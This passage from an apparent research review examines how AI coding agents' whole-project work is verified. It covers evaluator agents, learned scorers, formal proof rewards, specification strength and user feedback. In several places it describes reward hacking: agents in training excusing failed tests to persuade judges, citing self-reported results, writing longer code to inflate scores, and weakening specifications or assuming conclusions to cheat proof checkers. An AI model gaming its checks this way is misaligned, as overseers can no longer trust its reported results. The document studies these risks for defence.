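It's also uncertain how far the results apply to software without tests, where an evaluator would be most valuable. A specification vaguer than those in NL2Repo-Bench would give the evaluator less to put on its checklist, and the *TestSuiteBench* results with ordinary documentation suggest that the evaluator's own tests would be worse too.

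### Does filtering with the evaluator train a better model?

The team also tried using the evaluator for rejection sampling in training. They wrote specifications by working backwards from public GitHub repositories, then had a strong in-house model attempt to build the projects. Simple rules removed empty, malformed and timed-out attempts, which left 19,050 trajectories. The same model then graded these projects, and about half scored 8 or more.

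The team fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 Turbo on the accepted trajectories, on a random sample of the same size, and on all 19,050 trajectories. It saved the model every 150 steps and cut off network access during evaluation. Before training, the model scored 11.41.

| Training data | Trajectories | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 (at 426) | – |
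| Accepted by the evaluator | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 (at 426) | – |
| Everything | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

(The text of the paper gives 9,294 accepted trajectories rather than 9,139.)

At the end of training, the evaluator's selection beat the random sample by 1.91 points, though the random sample was ahead at 150 steps. The result suggests that the evaluator provides a meaningful signal, but the gap is too small to confirm it, contrary to what the team says. The run on all the data fell by 1.99 points between steps 300 and 450 and then rose by 3.60, with no change in the data. If a single run can move that much between checkpoints, a gap of 1.91 between two runs could easily be chance.

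Each score is an average of three runs, but the team doesn't report training the model more than once on each dataset. Several training runs with different random samples would show whether the gap is real.

The random sample raised the score by 10.20 points and the evaluator's selection raised it by 12.11, so most of the improvement did not depend on the evaluator. This is consistent with MindForge, which improved without a test filter.

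Training on all the trajectories without filtering gave the best score, 24.75. The team explains that twice as much data can make up for the lack of a filter, but uses more computing. That comparison leaves out the computing used for filtering. An agent had to inspect and grade all 19,050 projects to select the 9,139 trajectories, which made the final training run 174 steps shorter. The team doesn't report how much computing the grading took, so we can't tell whether filtering saved any overall.

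A filter should help more when most of the attempts are bad, or when the developer can train on only a small part of them. But this experiment doesn't compare the evaluator with inherited tests, which is the comparison that matters most for the dispute over tests. The projects came from public repositories, many of which presumably have tests, so the team could have trained a third model on the 9,139 attempts with the highest test scores. Without that model, we can't say whether the evaluator selects better or worse examples than inherited tests do.

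The in-house model graded its own work, so if it misread a requirement while building a project, it could misread it the same way while grading. The team doesn't name this model or say whether it was among the four they had tested as evaluators, so we don't know how well its scores agree with the test results.

### What happens if a model trains against the evaluator?

The team reports evidence only for using this evaluator for filtering. It explains what reinforcement learning with the evaluator would require and suggests revising the evaluator as the model improves, but it reports no such training. This is a large gap because the team warns that stronger models can learn to exploit such judges.

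In reinforcement learning, a model would earn reward for anything that raises the score, including a convincing explanation of why a broken feature is acceptable. It could therefore learn to encourage the third bad habit on the team's list, making excuses for failed tests.

A simple defence is to tell the judge to ignore what the project claims about itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of confirmation bias in judging agents, instructs the judge to rerun the tests itself, check that the code really changed, and match every requirement to something it has observed. The judge may not count as evidence a line such as "8 tests passing" in the agent's record, or a note that an expert has already approved the work. The title suggests that such rules don't make a judge immune to the bias. A project could therefore gain reward through its claims as well as its code, and nobody has yet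 measured how quickly a model in training would learn to do this.

### Adapting the tests and then reviewing the code

*Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines tests with model review in a benchmark called E2EDevBench. It has 50 Python projects averaging about 2,000 lines of code each. The agent gets only a list of requirements, without the function names or file layout that NL2Repo-Bench supplies, so the original tests usually can't run on its project.

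A second agent therefore rewrites the original tests to fit the new project, but it can't change the project's code. A model then reads the code, the test results and the requirements, and marks each requirement as implemented or not. It does this three times, and a requirement counts as implemented only if the model marks it so every time.

This deals with the problem of arbitrary names. If the original test calls `_split_where`, the second agent can look for the code that does the same job, or test the behaviour from outside. But the agent could also lose or weaken a test, and the researchers describe no check against that. The rewritten suites average about 25 tests per project, compared with about 120 in the original projects. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but much of the original coverage may have disappeared.

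The rewritten tests still found many errors that the coding agents had missed. On average, projects passed 93% of the tests the agents had written, but only 60% of the rewritten ones. An evaluator that ran only a project's own tests would have been badly misled, which supports the rule against doing so in version 3 of the Qwen Team's instructions.

The best agent implemented 53.5% of the requirements, although its projects passed about 80% of all tests, apparently including its own. The two percentages measure different things, but reviewing each requirement can also reveal what an agent's own tests leave out. An agent is unlikely to write a test for a feature it forgot, and in a sample of 1,000 unimplemented requirements, 32.4% concerned a feature that was missing altogether.

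Zeng and colleagues also compared the model's verdicts with people's, which the Qwen Team didn't do for its evaluator. Three computer science graduate students judged 546 requirements in ten projects. The model's verdicts matched each student's on 76% to 84% of the requirements, slightly less than the 78% to 88% on which the students agreed with one another.

That level of agreement would be useless for an all-or-nothing verdict on 55 requirements, the average in this sample, because at least one judgment would nearly always be wrong. It's much better for a score based on the share of requirements implemented. If a model judges 80% of both the implemented and the missing requirements correctly, a project with 80% of its requirements implemented would score 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68 on average, and one with 60% would score 0.56. The better project still scores higher, but the difference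 shrinks from 20 points to 12.

All of this assumes that the grading model makes the same errors on every project. If it overrates projects with tidy code or long comments, the agent can raise its score by writing tidier code or longer comments.

### Adding a code review to the test score

*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases 80% of the final score on tests and 20% on a code review. Its 20 tasks come from a website that automatically tests programming coursework, and most require C++. In the review, scripts check simple rules, such as a ban on certain libraries, and a model judges whether the code otherwise follows the specification. Although the benchmark is about complete projects, its averages imply that only five of the tasks start without any code.

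The review found problems that the tests couldn't detect. Some agents used forbidden headers, changed protected files or gave the finished program the wrong name. Others saved their work locally but never uploaded it. A script can catch many of these faults without a model's judgement. It can search for a forbidden header or compare a protected file with the original, and it will give the same result every time.

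On yes-or-no questions about whether a submission had broken a rule, the model matched the majority of human reviewers 85.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to flag code for a closer look, but about one verdict in seven was still wrong by the reviewers' standard.

The 80/20 formula would make a poor training reward, though, because it adds two scores that can't substitute for each other. An agent that passes every test by using a forbidden library could earn 80 points out of 100. The formula also gives credit for tidy code that fails its tests. On the five tasks that started from nothing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the Codex agent program got 31.88 for its test results and 83.23 in the review, for a total of 42.15. The review raised its score by about ten points, although most of what it built didn't work.

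Giving serious violations a reward of 0, as in SWE-Marathon, would avoid the first problem, as long as the check rarely flags an honest agent. If the model doing the check is wrong one time in seven, a single flag shouldn't be enough. A system could get a second judgment, or require the model to point to the forbidden import so that a script can confirm it.

*ICAE-Bench* measures correctness mainly with hidden functional tests and keeps a model's grades separate. The model compares the agent's source code with the reference implementation and gives one score each for range of behaviour, interfaces and design quality. This suits a benchmark, where readers can see them all, but the scores would still have to be combined into one number for training.

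### Where fixed checks agree better with people

None of these studies compares both the tests and the evaluator with human verdicts on whole projects. *OpenComputer* (2026) made this kind of comparison for agents carrying out tasks in ordinary desktop software. The researchers scored 120 attempts with a hand-coded verifier and with a model that chose which screenshots to examine, using the same checklists for both. The coded verifier's verdict matched the human reviewers' on 113 tasks, and the model's matched on 95.

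The gap was much smaller for single checklist items, where the two agreed with people 97.3% and 92.2% of the time. A task has several items, and a whole software project would have many more. Misjudging one item can change the verdict on the whole task.

The comparison somewhat understates what an evaluator agent can do with code. The model in *OpenComputer* had to work from screenshots, while the coded verifier could inspect the program's data directly. An evaluator agent can run the SQL database, read the files it writes and look at the exact rows it returns. But in doing so, the agent is writing and running its own tests. A test that has exposed a real error could go into a permanent suite, where it would take little compute to run on every later attempt and persuasion couldn't change its result.

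## Do learned scorers, formal proofs or user feedback reach whole projects?

An evaluator agent has to set up and run every project it grades. A learned scorer avoids that work by reading the code and predicting whether it is correct, without running anything. In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) built R4P, a learned scorer for bug fixes, because so much code has no tests. They examined pull requests from 11,854 popular Python projects. Only 28.11% of the suitable ones included changes to the tests, and a scorer could supply rewards for the rest.

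### Comparing patches without running them

R4P is a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. It receives a bug report and four proposed patches, reasons about them in writing, and lists the ones it judges correct. Its input includes no tests and no record of how an agent produced the patches. Comparing patches helps because one can reveal a mistake in another. For example, if one patch handles a missing dictionary key and another doesn't, the second may crash.

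R4P still learned from tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote six patches for each bug-fix task in SWE-Gym, and the researchers ran the tests to label each patch correct or incorrect. They then trained R4P by reinforcement learning on four patches at a time, and the reward was the share whose labels it predicted correctly.

R4P correctly judged 72.2% of 1,340 patches from other agents, compared with 61.9% for the same model before training and 76.2% for GPT-5. About half of the patches were correct, so R4P's J is roughly 2 × 0.722 − 1 = 0.44. That is well above 0, though R4P's errors, like a test suite's, probably aren't random.

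Xu and colleagues then used R4P's verdicts as the only reward for a simple agent that can search and edit code but not run it. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10.0 points to 26.2%. Using R4P to choose the best of 16 patches for each issue raised it further, to 32.8%. This shows that the verdicts are useful for training, but the comparison is with the untrained model, so we can't tell whether tests would have been a better reward for the same agent.

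The largest task in these experiments is one issue in an existing repository. Four patches for the same bug often change nearby lines, which makes them easy to compare. To compare four attempts at a 4,200-line database, the scorer would have to read 16,800 lines, and the attempts might share no files.

Showing a scorer more than the patch can improve its choices, but may also make it easier to game. The scorers in *R2E-Gym* (2025) also read the agent's trajectory. When the trajectory was removed, the share of problems for which they picked a correct patch from 26 attempts fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. Some of that drop may come from losing real evidence, such as the results of commands the agent ran. But the paper warns that these scorers can rely on heuristics, and an agent in training could learn to describe its work in whatever way earns a high score.

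### Learning from pairs of solutions

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained a scorer that gives each program a number and no explanation. It learned mainly from pairs of solutions to the same programming problem, where one solution passed every test and the other failed at least one. If the scorer gives solutions A and B the scores a and b, the chance it assigns to A being the better one is

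1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

With scores of 2 and 0, that chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scorer to make the chance high when A is the correct solution.

In reinforcement learning, the score then replaces the test result. A program with invalid syntax gets a reward of 0, and a formula converts every other score into a positive reward. Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 24,000 problems and measured their average success on four benchmarks of short programs:

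| Reward used in training | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.96% | 31.79% |
| SkyworkRM, a general-purpose scorer | 29.33% | 35.08% |
| AceCodeRM, another scorer for code | 33.19% | 38.17% |
| Tests, all or nothing | 37.01% | 39.12% |
| CodeScaler | 38.56% | 43.35% |

A scorer trained on test results can provide a better reward signal than the tests themselves. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its finer-grained rewards, which still rank attempts when all of them fail. The share of tests passed can also rank failed attempts, but Li and colleagues found no reliable benefit from using it as a reward on contest problems. The scorer's rewards may therefore reflect something more useful than the number of tests passed.

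The other two scorers did worse than the tests, so this result depends on the quality of the scorer. When the training set grew to 44,000 problems, training against SkyworkRM eventually collapsed. Training against CodeScaler on the larger set, without running any tests, raised the 8B model's score to 39.60%, 14.64 points above the original model. The first 24,000 problems had already supplied 13.60 of those points, so the additional 20,000 added only about one.

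CodeScaler's largest task is a single contest-sized program. To train a similar scorer for whole projects, a developer would need thousands of projects labelled as good or bad, and inherited tests are the obvious source of those labels. The scorer could then score projects that have no tests, but it would also learn to overlook the faults that the inherited tests miss.

### Rewarding a proof

A proof checker can establish that a program is correct for every possible input if someone has written a formal specification of what "correct" means. For `COUNT(dept)` in the SQL database, the specification might require the result to equal the number of rows whose department isn't missing. This is a postcondition, which must hold when the function finishes. The specification might also include a precondition, which must hold before the function starts, such as the table having a `dept` column.

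The checker turns the program and its specification into smaller statements, called proof obligations, and tries to prove each one automatically. It usually needs annotations in the code, such as a statement of what stays true every time a loop repeats.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write the code and these annotations together. Nearly every attempt fails at first, so their reward gives partial credit for each kind of obligation. Postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety obligations (such as never reading past the end of an array) 0.5, and loop and termination obligations 0.25.

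Suppose the specification for `COUNT(dept)` leads to two postconditions, four safety obligations and one obligation to show that the function stops. An attempt that proves everything except one postcondition earns

(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1) / 1.75 = 0.71

A complete proof earns 1 plus a bonus of 2.

A model could also cheat by weakening the specification or by making the checker assume what the model should prove. An audit checks for both. A program with an altered specification can score at most 0, and one that assumes its conclusion can score at most −2, so an honest partial proof always scores at least as high.

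Training raised the share of tasks with a complete proof from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out programs from DafnyBench, a set of human-written programs in the language Dafny. With a pass-or-fail reward instead of partial credit, and otherwise identical settings, the share reached only 71.0%. Without the system's second model, which only repairs proofs, it was 88.7%.

On SWE-Proof, the score rose from 56.3% to 100%, or to 87.5% without the second model. SWE-Proof uses the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, but each proof is about a separate Python program that models how the fix should behave. The median specification has 117 lines and eight postconditions, compared with 16 lines and two postconditions in DafnyBench.

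A proof about the model program doesn't guarantee that the real repository works. When the agent also had to submit a patch to the repository, the share of issues whose patch passed the project's tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. The tests still rejected more than a quarter of the patches, though some may have been wrongly rejected, given the flaws OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

The largest proof task therefore covers the behaviour behind one issue, and both benchmarks supply the specification. For the whole SQL database, someone would have to specify formally what every kind of query returns and what must survive a crash. That could take even more work than writing the tests.

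### When the specification is too weak

A program can satisfy its specification and still be wrong if the specification requires too little. An extreme case in Dafny is `ensures true`, a postcondition that every result satisfies. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes a less obvious case, in which a function is meant to return the largest number in a list, but its specification only requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. Returning 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 would satisfy that specification.

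SpecRL trains a model to write specifications for existing programs. It runs the program to get the correct output, replaces that output with wrong ones, and counts how many of them the specification rejects. Here the weak specification applies only to non-empty lists and has the single requirement above. The stronger one also requires the result to be in the list:

| Input | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
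|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty list | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The weak specification scores 1/4 and the stronger one 3/4, although the correct program satisfies both. Neither defines what the program should return for an empty list, so neither rejects the last output.

With this score as part of the reward, the output of a 7B model passed verification 49.96% more often than that of one trained by imitation, and its specifications scored 26.46% higher for completeness. These are relative increases, not percentage points. Each task is a single Dafny method.

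SpecRL treats the program's outputs as correct, so it turns the program's mistakes into requirements, as differential testing does. For software that doesn't exist yet, a person would have to supply the wrong outputs. That might still be a good use of an expert's time, because rejecting an answer of 100 is much easier than writing a complete formal specification.

### Users as verifiers

The person who asked for the software knows best what it should do. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team extracted rewards from real conversations between a coding assistant and its company's senior engineers. An engineer who replies "No, revert it" is clearly rejecting the work, and one who explains the same request again is probably unhappy too.

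A language model, Qwen-Plus, labelled each user reply as positive, negative or neutral, and had to quote the words that supported its label. This produced 125,528 annotated trajectories with 535,737 labelled rounds, where a round is one user message and the assistant's full response. Excluding the opening requests, users complained more often than they praised, with 20.0% of labels negative, 3.5% positive and 76.6% neutral.

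The team's training method, Span-KTO, applies each label to a span, which is everything the assistant did in response to one request. For each span it calculates

r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model)

The value of r is 0.69 if training has doubled a span's probability and −0.69 if training has halved it. Span-KTO compares r with a running average, raising r for spans that users approved and lowering it for spans they rejected. This effect weakens as r moves far above the average for approved spans or far below it for rejected ones. Span-KTO trains the model to imitate neutral spans.

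A model trained with Span-KTO scored 28.1% on Aone-bench, an internal benchmark, while one trained to imitate the conversations without the feedback labels scored 14.8%. The 13.3-point gain is therefore the effect of the feedback, not of the training as a whole. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was smaller, from 54.2% to 59.8%.

When the team left user-rejected work out of ordinary fine-tuning, the average score on three bug-fix benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. Rejected work evidently contains many useful steps, such as finding the right file before making the wrong change.

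None of the five benchmarks in the experiment requires a whole project, and the method would have trouble assigning feedback to the right parts of one. In an ordinary conversation, the engineer comments every few steps. If the request is "build this database", the entire project is one span, so a complaint about the date format would also count against the query parser and the storage code.

Users also can't report problems they haven't noticed. A database that loses data after a crash may get no complaints for months. Feedback arrives only after deployment, so a developer must already have an agent that people find worth using. User feedback can improve such an agent, but it can't supply the first rewards for a new kind of task.

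### Does the verifier have to improve with the agent?

The Qwen Team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", where "policy" means the model in training. The team describes a cycle in which the verifier helps the agent improve, the agent then exploits the verifier or stops benefiting from it, and a better verifier restarts progress.

Once a model proves every SWE-Proof task on every attempt, it can learn nothing more from them, even if it never exploits the reward. The checker doesn't cause this problem, and harder tasks would fix it. To support the team's claim, we need evidence that a fixed verifier becomes less accurate, or easier to fool, as agents get better.

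In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) used weaker models' attempts at contest problems to train scorers to find the one correct solution among two to five attempts. Accuracy fell by 4.85% on average when the attempts came from stronger models, and by 14.2% when the wrong solutions passed 70% to 90% of the tests instead of at most half. The best scorer's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 83.7% with stronger models and to 66.8% with the harder comparisons.

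This supports a mild version of the claim, since a better agent's mistakes are more likely to be nearly right. But a scorer that picks correctly two times in three from up to five solutions is still useful. Nobody trained a model against these scorers, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly a model would learn to exploit them.

The Qwen Team's experiments don't compare a fixed verifier with a revised one. The team kept adding patterns to its trajectory monitor during training but reports no run that kept the original list. It also trained models to build web pages, with different judges as the reward. With judges given only the code and screenshots, the models learned to write increasingly long code to raise their scores. A judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this. This is a good reason to start with a better judge, but it doesn't show that the judge must keep changing.

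### Revising the checks between attempts

Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, deliberately keep the verifier fixed while the agent works. If the checks changed at the same time, a higher score might only mean that the checks had become easier. Their system builds a set of checks for each task and then works in rounds:

1. It tests the checks on examples that should pass, examples with a deliberate error, and near misses. Language models label these examples without seeing the checks.
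2. It repairs faulty checks, accepting a repair only if it fixes at least one error and every example the checks already judged correctly stays correct.
3. It freezes the checks. The agent uses them to revise its work, and the system selects one of the results.
4. It uses any problems found along the way to improve the checks for the next round.

For instance, a weekly report lists the work as 92% complete, but a check that recalculates the figure from the original data gives 78%.

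Feng and colleagues compared the checks with the official graders of two benchmarks. For 82.3% of pairs on one benchmark and 80.5% on the other, the checks did not reverse the grader's order. This measure counts ties as agreement, so checks that gave everything the same score would get 100%. However, agreement was slightly higher on the tasks that the paper classes as distinguishable.

The share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on one benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the other. Always delivering the agent's revised version did better on this measure, at 56.0% and 87.5%, so the checks were more useful for guiding revisions than for deciding which version to deliver. The system also does much more work than a single attempt, and the paper doesn't compare the two with the amount of work held equal.

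*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison needed to check the Qwen Team's claim, though on a small scale. One agent does the task and another evaluates the result. Both use written instructions, checklists and procedures, which the system revises over three rounds without changing the models' weights. For example, if the evaluator finds a contact list that the first agent reported as unavailable, the system tells the first agent how to retrieve such files and tells the evaluator to check similar claims in future.

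It adopts a new evaluator only if a fixed reviewer finds the new evaluator's report better supported than the old evaluator's report on the same work. The reviewer must prefer the new report regardless of which one it reads first.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Fixed evaluator | Revised evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, office workflows | 22.3% | 35.4% | 37.0% |
| Banking conversations | 35.1% | 47.1% | 49.5% |
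| GDPval, professional documents | 70.8% | 81.1% | 82.4% |

Revising the evaluator raised scores on all three benchmarks, but only by 1.3 to 2.4 points, which is about the size of the ordinary variation between runs. Each figure is an average of three runs. A fixed evaluator already produced most of the improvement over a single attempt.

A longer process might show a larger benefit. Three rounds give an agent little time to outgrow its evaluator, and the system starts over on every task. The model's weights are also fixed, so it can't learn to exploit the evaluator in the way the Qwen Team fears. *Reward Engine* has the same limitation, because it suggests using the checks for reinforcement learning but doesn't try it.

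Neither system built a whole software project. To test the claim at that scale, researchers would need to train the same agent twice on whole projects, once with a fixed verifier and once with one that developers revise at intervals. They could then check, with hidden tests that neither verifier uses, whether the revisions had produced better software or only changed the agent's habits.
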